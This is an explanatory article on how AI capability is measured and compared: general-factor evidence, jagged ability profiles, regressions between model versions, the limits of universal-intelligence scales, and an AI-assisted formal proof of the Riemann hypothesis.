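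### Evidence for one general factor

If all abilities rose and fell together, the choice of weights would hardly affect the ranking. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. In people, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation, called the first component, typically accounts for 40–60% of it.

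Language models' benchmark scores show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so a model that is good at one kind of task is usually good at the others. Epoch AI uses a single index for this reason.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how they first fitted it. The formula is

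score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b says how sharply scores on b rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and equals 50% when capability and difficulty are the same. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 33% for GPT-4o, whose estimated capability was 1.77, and 88% for GPT-5, at 2.65.

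Ho and colleagues started with only the scores, 1,324 of them from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible combinations. They estimated the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, adjusting them until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through other models that link them. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian method, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data.

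Epoch AI rescales the published scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, and it states that there is no maximum. In its data from September 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro second at 161.7, but their uncertainty ranges (159.3–165.8 and 159.0–164.9) overlap almost completely.

The index also predicts a measure outside the benchmarks, the estimated time people need for the tasks that a model can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, and the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of these times. Single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%.

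### Why the factor may be weaker than it looks

Epoch AI acknowledges that including models released years apart raises the correlations between benchmark scores, because such models differ on almost everything. Krakauer (2026) tried to remove this effect in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Across 19 models scored on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation, and for 77% after Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from each score. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found 66%. All three figures are higher than the typical range for people.

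Krakauer also reports that the factor is getting weaker. It accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers starting to specialise instead of following the same recipe. However, each figure comes from only seven models, so one or two unusual releases could produce the difference.

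Krakauer then removed the general factor. Two harder benchmarks, of competition mathematics and graduate-level science, still grouped together, as did school arithmetic and coding. Correlations between the two groups were strongly negative, and Krakauer concludes that progress in one comes at the expense of the other. The negative values are weak evidence of this because all five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the general factor, so removing it forces each model's remainders to add up to about zero. The correlations between benchmarks must then average around −0.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer found −0.24. The grouping may be real, but a test found no component beyond the first that was stronger than chance would produce.

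Other evidence of separate abilities is also modest. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a borderline significant second component that combines strength at multi-step computer tasks with weakness at vision and mathematics. Other researchers have found three factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, such studies get different results because they use different sets of models and too narrow a range of benchmarks.

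Even a strong general factor wouldn't show that models have one underlying ability. In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues showed that separate mental processes produce the same correlations between test scores if they help each other develop. Language models also share much of their training data, and developers who spend more on computing tend to improve all of a model's abilities at once.

### A general factor and a jagged profile can coexist

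Suppose three models score 80, 85 and 90 at language and 20, 25 and 30 at planning. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet each model scores 60 points higher at language than at planning. Factor analysis uses only the differences between models, so it can't detect a gap that all the models share.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems and found profiles with similar shapes but different overall levels. The strongest abilities included language, social cognition and knowledge of facts and concepts, and the weakest included planning, object permanence and reasoning about how to reach a goal. A single score may therefore rank these models well but be a poor guide to what each can do.

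A profile of eight or ten abilities is too coarse to show some unevenness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* uses "jagged" for a model that answers one question correctly and then gets a very similar one wrong with equal confidence. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists several other uses of the term, including large differences in behaviour after small changes in training, and applies its own measure to ideas in different branches of science. It describes the systematic study of jaggedness as being at an early stage, so jaggedness scores from different papers may not measure the same thing.

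### Solving research problems and judging research

In 2026, models became good at research mathematics but remained poor at judging research proposals. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported mid-year that the best model had got six or seven of ten research-level problems basically right. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Models had to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The experienced researchers had an estimated accuracy of 77%, while the models ranged from about 41% to 60%, with Claude Fable 5 at the top.

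Raw scores of 60% on one test and 60–70% on the other look even. The difference appears only when they are compared with human performance. Hardly anyone could solve even one of the mathematics problems, whereas random guessing gives 50% on average on TASTE. With 92 pairs, guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times out of 20, and Fable 5 was only at the edge of that range.

A human-agnostic scale cannot replace people in this case, because people supply the answers. Anthropic explains that human judgement has to serve as the truth because the work is so hard to verify, and the benchmark therefore uses pairs on which researchers agree. A low score shows that a model disagrees with these researchers. It probably also shows poor judgement, but only to the extent that the researchers are right.

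GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, appears to have a similar gap. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz credits it with "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". Users say it has proved things that Claude Opus 5.5 could not, but Mowshowitz finds that it struggles to work out what people want from it. Its score on Epoch AI's index is level with Claude Fable's and does not reflect this gap. However, Astra has the top score on TasteVal, another test of research taste, although Mowshowitz notes that the test may measure experimental design instead and that a critic found serious problems with it.

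### Is intelligence a quantity at all?

A more basic objection is that intelligence may not be a quantity that a score can measure. A December 2026 essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it are made up of smaller ones, as with length. Psychologists had assigned numbers to intelligence without checking this. An IQ score gives someone's position relative to other people, so a person with an IQ of 140 does not have twice as much intelligence as a person with an IQ of 70. The essay compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

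The data can't establish that equal steps on Epoch AI's index represent equal gains in intelligence, although Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in Ho and colleagues' formula. Someone could relabel them 10, 100 and 1,000, relabel the difficulties to match, and rewrite the formula to compare ratios instead of differences. Every predicted score would stay the same, but the second step would now be ten times as large as the first. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of the index's intervals. Straight-line forecasts of "intelligence" therefore depend partly on the choice of labels.

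The objection does not rule out rankings, which need only an order. The Mohs scale correctly predicts that diamond will scratch corundum, and relabelling the capabilities does not change the order of the three models. The objection also does not affect the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4, which holds for each ability separately.

This is also less of a problem for Hernández-Orallo's measure of search effort. Steps of computation are a genuine quantity, because two searches run one after the other take the sum of their steps. The difficulty of a task is based on such a count, and a system's ability can then be defined as the difficulty it can handle. Against formal measures in general, the essay cites Leike and Hutter's proof that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. That result shows that there are many quantities to measure rather than none, one for each reference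 machine, and that someone has to choose between them.

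## When a newer model version scores lower

A capability profile can also show how a model has changed between versions. Researchers use "regression" for three different events, and each needs its own evidence. The newer version may get a particular question wrong that the older one got right, which is called a negative flip. It may do worse on average at one ability, such as writing code for graphics chips. Or its overall score may fall. King's College London's announcement about SuperARC did not make clear which of these happened to the newer versions that did worse.

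### Negative flips come with almost every update

Suppose the older version answers 70% of questions correctly and the newer one 75%, and that their errors are independent. A question that one version gets wrong is then no harder than usual for the other.

| | Newer version right | Newer version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version right | 52.5% | 17.5% | 70% |
| Older version wrong | 22.5% | 7.5% | 30% |
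| Total | 75% | 25% | 100% |

If an older version of a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a newer version answers 75%, and their errors are independent, then 17.5% of all questions are negative flips, which the older version got right and the newer one gets wrong. The newer version is better overall, yet someone who relied on the older version's correct answers loses a quarter of them. Two versions of one model usually share many errors, so the real figure should be lower. The same two scores are possible with anywhere from 0% to 25% negative flips.

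A small test can easily rank two model versions in the wrong order. If the newer version is truly five points better, the measured gain on a 100-question test has a standard error of about six points, so the newer version would score lower in roughly one test out of five. It takes about 640 questions to bring the standard error down to half the size of the gain.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counts negative flips in five updates of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its flip rate is the share of the older version's correct answers that the newer version gets wrong. The table shows this rate for MMLU-Pro (academic multiple-choice questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

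| Update | Change in accuracy, MMLU-Pro (points) | Flip rate, MMLU-Pro | Change in accuracy, GSM8K (points) | Flip rate, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

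On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 of 3,000 questions correctly. Qwen3 got 365 of those (29%) wrong but answered about 428 others correctly, a net gain of 63. If the two versions' errors had been independent, Qwen3 would have gotten 56% of the older version's correct answers wrong, so their correct answers overlap much more than they would by chance.

Some of these flips are probably due to chance. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question, the models did little better than guessing, and flip rates ranged from 29% to 47%. A model that guesses right once has a three-in-four chance of guessing wrong the next time. Sheng and Lu also collected only one answer per question from each version. If two identical models each answered a question correctly 80% of the time, a single comparison would record a negative flip 16% of the time. They cite Cacioli, who argues that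 asking each question several times measures change more reliably.

Sheng and Lu wanted a warning sign that would let an operator send risky questions to a person or back to the older version. The obvious candidate is the newer model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer. They measured how often each signal ranked a random negative flip as riskier than a random question that both versions got right, where chance would be 50%. Low confidence did so 82–85% of the time on MMLU-Pro, but only 42% of the time for the Gemma update on HumanEval, a small coding benchmark.

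For code and harder maths, comparing the two versions directly often helped, for example by measuring how much less likely the older one would have been to write the newer one's answer. But this did not help for every update, and combining several signals rarely beat the best single one. Confidence also became much less useful, falling to 59–63% on MMLU-Pro, when Sheng and Lu stopped assuming that the operator knows which questions the older version got right. In three trials, they sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the older version, and the only clear gain was 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three questions.

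These models are small, they answered without a separate reasoning phase, and the newest dates from April 2025, so their flip rates are a poor guide to current leading models. The arithmetic still applies to any pair of versions, and a list of negative flips is evidence of decline only if they outnumber the questions that the newer version got right and the older one got wrong.

### One ability can fall while the average barely moves

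Breaking results down by skill shows where most of the losses occur. Microsoft's *Eureka* (2024) compared Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found a regression rate of 23% on book searches that required a person's name in the title. On most types of formatting instruction, the two models succeeded on the same items more than 80% of the time.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) looked for such losses in emotional support. Each of 49 models held short conversations with a simulated user who was grieving, lonely or facing another difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the model from 1 to 10 on nine abilities, including advice restraint, which means listening without rushing to offer solutions when the user only wants to be heard.

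GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on advice restraint across 26 scenarios that both models completed, with an uncertainty range of 1.67 to 3.17. The average over all nine abilities fell by only 0.32. A drop of 2.44 in one ability lowers the average of nine by 0.27, so anyone looking only at the average could easily have missed it.

Across 26 updates and nine abilities, some large drops would appear by chance. Huang and colleagues shuffled the data to test this, and a drop this big appeared less than 0.5% of the time. The next largest fall in advice restraint was 0.47, from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6.

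An earlier draft of the study also reported a fall of 0.629 for Claude Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had only four scenarios in common. On 30 shared scenarios, Opus 4.7 scored 0.30 points higher, with a range from −0.13 to +0.75. This is consistent with a small improvement or no change. The apparent regression came from comparing the models on too few shared scenarios.

GPT-5 still scored lower on matched data, but the size of the drop depends on the judge. Two judges from other companies, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, gave GPT-5's ordinary replies about 2.3 points more than Claude did, so the true drop may be much smaller than 2.44. A simple word count also supports a drop, since GPT-5 offered unsolicited advice in 35% of its turns and GPT-4.1 in 18%.

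GPT-5 could still hold back when instructed to. When Huang and colleagues told it to reflect and validate, and not to advise unless asked, one judge's score for it rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, above the 8.27 GPT-4.1 received without those instructions. The other two judges measured a gain of about 1.5 to 1.7, and all three found that the instructions changed GPT-4.1's score little. A worse default is a real problem for users, but it differs from a loss of ability, and a test with only one prompt cannot distinguish the two. GPT-5.4 later recovered 1.71 points.

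### AutoLab: three updates gained and one lost

*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 36 engineering tasks. In each task, a model starts with a program that works but is slow or otherwise poor, and has between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 is the maximum. Each model attempted every task three times with the same harness, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results. The table gives average scores for four pairs of successive versions.

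| Update | Overall | Graphics-chip code | Model development | Puzzles | System optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 to M2.7 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.07 → 0.12 | 0.36 → 0.42 | 0.27 → 0.26 | 0.22 → 0.25 |
| Kimi K2.5 to K2.6 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.28 → 0.25 | 0.46 → 0.42 | 0.45 → 0.48 | 0.37 → 0.52 |
| MiMo V2 Pro to V2.5 Pro | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.27 → 0.18 | 0.35 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.34 → 0.39 |
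| Qwen 3.5 Plus to 3.6 Plus | 0.37 → 0.27 | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.42 → 0.39 | 0.37 → 0.26 | 0.39 → 0.29 |

Only Qwen's overall score fell, by 0.09 before rounding. But every newer version scored lower than its predecessor in at least one category. The drops in graphics-chip code are the least certain, because that category has only four tasks.

Chance probably doesn't explain Qwen's overall drop. On a typical task, Qwen 3.6 Plus's score varied by about 0.16 between attempts. Averaged over 108 attempts, this variation leaves an uncertainty of roughly 0.02 in the difference between two such models.

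It is less clear that Qwen 3.6 Plus became a worse engineer. Xu and colleagues read every attempt that scored zero and found that this model often used up its whole time budget without submitting anything. On one task, it discarded a better solution than the one it submitted because it wrongly concluded that the better one broke the rules. Poor use of time is a weakness on long tasks, though a test with a looser time limit might not reveal it.

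The harness may matter as much as the version. On 25 of the tasks, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 with one harness and 0.64 with another that included instructions to keep optimising. That 0.43 gap is more than four times as large as Qwen's drop. Xu and colleagues did not try other harnesses with either Qwen version, so the regression might shrink or reverse with a different one.

### The same update can help with one prompt and hurt with another

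Search engine researchers increasingly use language models to grade how relevant each result is to a query. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested 23 versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models while keeping the prompts fixed. One prompt asked directly for a grade from 0 to 3. The other had the model check the text against a list of questions, and a rule turned the results into a grade. The table shows how often the grade exactly matched a human assessor's on data from 2019.

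| Update | Direct prompt | Question-list prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 39.0% → 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% → 42.8% | 47.9% → 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8% → 36.1% | 15.2% → 56.4% |

GPT-5 Mini would look like a serious regression to a team using the direct prompt and like an improvement to a team using the list of questions. Random variation explains little of either result if GPT models behave like Gemini Flash, whose accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points when Yu and colleagues repeated the test three times.

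With the direct prompt, GPT-5 Mini may also have judged relevance nearly as well as before, since the correlation between its grades and the human ones fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. If a judge marks everything one grade lower, correlation stays the same but exact agreement falls sharply. Much of the drop in exact agreement may therefore come from a different use of the scale, which a rewritten prompt could correct.

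With the direct prompt, 28.0% of all judgments in this update were negative flips, which is nearly half of the judgments GPT-4o Mini got right. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgments, but that cannot be right. GPT-4o Mini was correct on 56–60% of the items, so losing 28% of those would lower accuracy by at most 17 points, and it actually fell by more than 20. Small updates caused far fewer negative flips, such as 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

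Yu and colleagues asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to explain thousands of flips within the Gemini Flash family. With the direct prompt, the most common fault was giving too much weight to one detail, at 31%. With the list of questions, 33% came from setting too strict a threshold, and in 18% the final grade contradicted the model's reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to the family it was examining, but a manual check of 50 cases supported its explanations.

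Even the limit on answer length can change which version scores higher. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave 50 maths problems to Microsoft's Phi-3 and its successor Phi-3.5. With a limit of 128 tokens, Phi-3 scored 30% and Phi-3.5 scored 16%. At 256 tokens both scored 34%, and at 512 Phi-3.5 led with 40% to Phi-3's 36%. A plausible reason is that the limit cut off some solutions before the final answer. With only 50 problems, even the largest gap, 14 points, is less than two standard errors, so chance may account for part of this pattern.

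### One version name can cover different behaviour

The comparisons so far assume that a version stays the same while people test it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou questioned this in 2023 by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-4, which users reached under the same name. They reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Critics pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and 0% by always answering "not prime". The drop could therefore reflect a change in which answer the model tended to give, without any loss of mathematical ability. When the researchers added numbers that were not prime, accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, which is about what random guessing would score.

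Developers now publish dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed, but two studies from October 2026 found unexplained changes in Claude Opus 5's results. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested models on 30 flawed problems and counted how many each model rejected. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three runs, while its predecessor, Opus 4.8, rejected 7 in one run. In a fresh run, Opus 5 rejected 12 and Opus 4.8 rejected 9, so the improvement had almost disappeared. The researchers could not tell whether the model itself had changed or its results vary more than the first three runs suggested.

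*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) provides stronger evidence of a temporary change. It put the same questions to chatbots every day for a month. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, Opus 5 gave noticeably more neutral ratings. At its highest effort setting, the share of ratings that meant "no material effect" rose to 14%, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. The shift ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and the company had published no change to Opus 5's instructions. A comparison of the two versions using data from that week would have included the effect of this temporary shift as well as the update.

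### Voters grew harsher towards unchanged models

People's ratings of a model's answers can fall even when the model hasn't changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) showed this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The researchers kept only the votes on pairs of models whose versions do not change, such as dated versions and models with published weights, which left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

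For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Over the same months of 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often as before. Rising standards can lead voters to reject both answers more often without changing which one they think is better. Suppose a voter rates two answers 5 and 6 out of 10. If the voter accepts anything above 4, the second answer wins. If the voter has come to expect at least 7, both are bad, although the second is still better.

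Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations. The trend was still 1.57 points a month after they adjusted for the language, difficulty and length of the prompts, and 1.30 for easy English prompts, so harder questions did not fully explain it. Changes to the website did not explain it either. The same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the trend did not come only from tougher voters arriving. People who joined later were also harsher from their first vote.

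This probably happened because people got used to better models. Based on the site's ratings, an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes was about the same at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%). But anything else that grew steadily over those months could have had the same effect, and the data don't show whether voters raised their standards or read more closely. The log contains no text, so the researchers could not check whether voters were judging similar prompts, and it identifies voters by network address, which several people can share.

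Complaints that a model has got worse are weak evidence unless an unchanged model was rated the same way at the same time. Chen and colleagues found that 17 of 18 unchanged models appeared to decline significantly. When they estimated the monthly drift from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average decline shrank from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could also correct for drift by including an old version in every round of human ratings.

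### Does training for human-centred benchmarks cause regressions?

Zenil's team attributed the weaker SuperARC results of some newer versions to developers optimising models for tests based on human abilities. This is possible, because further training changes weights that a model also uses for other things. But several other causes would also lower scores, and they would produce different patterns of results.

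| Possible cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Training for human-centred benchmarks | Scores rise on the benchmarks that developers train for and fall on other abilities, and more of this training produces a larger fall |
| Chance | The drop disappears with more questions or repeated runs |
| A prompt or harness that suited the older version | The drop shrinks or reverses with a different prompt or harness |
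| A change in default behaviour | An instruction restores the old performance |
| A smaller or cheaper model under the next version number | Scores fall on most abilities, including the human-centred benchmarks |
| Further training of any kind | Some older abilities suffer whatever the new training material is |
| A change in how the company runs the model | The same version gives different results on different days |
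| Stricter judges | Ratings of unchanged models fall as well |

Training has sometimes improved one measure while worsening another. In 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that early models often avoided questions they could not answer. Larger models with more training to follow instructions were right more often, but they also gave more wrong answers because they seldom declined. Developers had trained the models to be more helpful, and a score that counts only correct answers did not reflect the increase in wrong ones.

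Huang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for GPT-5. They suspect that training on human preferences rewards solving the user's problem so strongly that the model solves problems even when it should listen. They call this a hypothesis that nobody can test without access to the training. This cause would differ from the one Zenil's team proposed, because people's preferences are not benchmarks and an instruction was enough to undo the effect.

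The other version comparisons do little to support the claim about benchmarks. AutoLab's tasks come from human engineers and the search grades come from human assessors, so models also regress on tests with a human reference. Developers may not have trained for these particular tests, so the claim could still hold, but falling scores are not specific to human-agnostic tests. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.7 scored slightly below Opus 4.6, but Opus 5 then scored far above both. If developers were training ever harder for human-centred benchmarks throughout, this did not prevent a very large gain on unfamiliar games.

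An experiment could settle the question for a given model. Researchers would take one saved copy of an openly available model and train several duplicates for the same number of steps:

1. One group trains on material that resembles popular human-centred benchmarks.
2. Another group trains on ordinary text.
3. A third group trains on computer-generated tasks unlike those in the final test.

Each group needs several duplicates with different random starting conditions, because a single training run may turn out unusually well or badly. The researchers would then give these models and the original the same two tests. One would contain new questions in the style of the human-centred benchmarks, and the other would test compression, using sequences long enough that stating the rule takes less space than copying the sequence. Both would need many hundreds of questions, several prompts and repeated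 runs, with and without code execution.

If the claim is right, the benchmark group should improve on the human-centred exam but score below the original model on the compression test, while the other groups' compression scores should not drop. Doubling the benchmark training should make the drop larger. If all three groups got worse at compression, the cause would be further training in general. If the benchmark group recovered with a different prompt, the training would have changed how it responds by default but left the ability intact. If its score never dropped, the explanation would be wrong for that model, although a larger one might behave differently.

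Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment on their leading models. The developers could do a weaker version with little extra work, since they save copies of a model during training and could publish a compression score for each copy next to its benchmark results. A drop in the compression score that started with the benchmark training would be much better evidence than a comparison of two finished products, which may differ in size, data, default behaviour and software.

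## What distance from a universal target can mean

A researcher can show that a newer model has got worse with any test that both versions can take, but showing that every model is still far from the top also requires a defined top and a scale on which the gap is meaningful. People who make the second claim have at least three different tops in mind. One is AIXI, the uncomputable agent with the highest universal intelligence. Another is the ideal Zenil described to Nautilus, a system that is "flawless" at abstracting the key features of data and predicting whatever is predictable. The most familiar is full marks on a human-referenced test.

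| Target | Can a real system reach it? | Can anyone calculate the score? | Do equal gaps in score mean equal gaps in ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI's maximum | Not exactly, though computable agents can come very close | No, only estimate it | No, because the simplest environments count for most |
| Flawless abstraction and prediction | No | Only for data whose shortest program someone knows | Not necessarily, even if the gaps are equal in bits |
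| Full marks on a human-referenced test | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

### The gap to AIXI

AIXI does not have a perfect score, since no agent can do well in both of Hutter's heaven-and-hell environments. The gap between an agent and AIXI therefore depends on both of their scores, which are unknown. Like Legg and Veness, Schaul and colleagues would estimate an agent's score from a random sample of environments. But nobody can run AIXI on the same sample, so its score, which is the top of the scale, stays unknown.

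The highest achievable score on a test can be much lower than the top of its scale. Legg and Veness's AIQ test repeats every environment with the rewards reversed, so an environment that ignores what the agent does adds nothing to any agent's score. If 40% of the environments were like this, no agent could average more than 60 on a scale that runs up to 100, and an agent that scored 30 would be at least halfway to the highest achievable score.

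Universal intelligence has a meaningful unit, expected reward in a randomly drawn environment, but equal gaps in reward can correspond to very different gaps in ability. An agent that matched AIXI on a finite list of environments carrying 99% of the weight, and earned nothing anywhere else, would be within 0.01 of the maximum. It could still fail at everything more complicated, which might well include chess and all of higher mathematics.

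### Why no system can be flawless

Flawless abstraction would mean finding the shortest program for any data, which no computer program can do. Flawless prediction is also impossible. For any program that predicts binary digits, a second program can run it, check which digit it predicts next, and output the other one. The resulting sequence follows a rule only slightly longer than the predictor, so it is not random, but the predictor gets every digit wrong. Zenil asks for predictions only where they are possible, but the predictor still fails under that restriction, because a different program could predict the sequence perfectly.

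A test with a fixed set of sequences can still have a perfect score, as the KoLMogorov Test does, but nobody could be sure they had reached it.

Zenil also says people cannot be superintelligent in this sense, because the target has to be "superhuman and flawless". People therefore fall short of it too, by an amount nobody has measured.

### Scales that rank and scales with distances

Words such as "near" and "far" need a scale on which the size of a gap is meaningful. Finishing times in a race form such a scale, since a one-minute gap means the same anywhere in the list, but finishing places give only an order.

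As with Epoch AI's index, rescaling the scores without changing their order shows whether a claim depends on distances. Suppose a system completes every level of ARC-AGI-3 but needs 20 times as many actions as the human player. The official formula squares the ratio, so the system scores 0.25%, the same as Claude Opus 4.6 at the test's launch. Without the square, it would score 5%. A third scale could count how many times the system would have to halve its actions to match the human player, which is a little over four. All three scales rank systems that complete every level in the same order, but the same performance looks very far from the human player's on the first scale and fairly close on the third.

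Saying that a system is halfway to a target also requires a fixed starting point and a fixed end. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* mentions a 2025 estimate that AI had achieved 88% of the capabilities necessary for general intelligence, and finds little justification for such figures. In the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5 at 57%. Much of the difference presumably comes from which capabilities each list counts as necessary.

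When people call a goal far away, they often mean it will take a long time to reach. Scores are a poor guide to how long, as the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows.

### The argument from low scores

Zenil's team reported that leading models mostly failed to get beyond "print" answers in SuperARC. A reader could easily conclude that the models are far from general intelligence. That conclusion needs five premises:

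1. The test measures general intelligence, or an ability that no generally intelligent system could lack.
2. The low scores come from a lack of that ability, and not from the format, the length of the sequences or missing tools.
3. The models in the test are similar to the ones in use now.
4. A score near the bottom of the scale means that a system has little of the ability.
5. The top of the scale is roughly where general intelligence begins.

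The second premise is doubtful because copying is the best answer for a short enough sequence. The third becomes weaker with every release, and current systems can write and run code. The fourth needs a scale with distances. A compression rate has a unit, since a program that is ten bits shorter saves ten bits on any sequence. But a system that has almost found a rule and one that has found no pattern may both print the sequence and get the same score.

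The fifth premise fails if the top means flawless performance. People are the only agreed example of general intelligence, and by Zenil's own definition they are not at the top. A model could be far from flawless and still match or surpass people. To avoid this, a tester would have to give people the same sequences and measure the model's distance from them, which would bring back the human reference.

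The first premise concerns what general intelligence consists of. One way to check it is to look at what the models can do outside the test.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement from 1859 about a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had obtained a new result on a related question but could not resolve the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that OpenAI announced on 6 October that one of its models had proved a weaker version. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

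The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers made four checks:

1. The statement is the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts in number theory had already examined.
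2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several separate programs checked the logic. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that only a week earlier forecasters had put the date of a proof at 2035. Yudkowsky adds that the choice of problem matters because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. With earlier results, one could ask whether AI was only solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

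### Does the proof need what the test measures?

Compression tests may measure a real ability that proving theorems does not require. Claude's proof, at seventeen million lines of code, is more like the astronomers' long records in Zenil's example than the few laws that replaced them. Alpöge acknowledged that many of the lines were unnecessary. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". If compression is a separate ability, a system could score low on it and still produce a historic proof. The score would partly reflect how concisely the system explains things, but would not predict well which problems it can solve.

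Claude's later work on the proof counts against this reading. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions within five days. One has about 300,000 lines and is easier to follow. The other has about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines, which makes it more than 200 times shorter than the original. Both prove the same results, and independent checks of the shorter one found no errors. Claude can evidently compress an argument a great deal when people direct it and a checker catches mistakes. People still find the result hard to understand, and an account of the ideas written for mathematicians runs to 265 pages and has gaps.

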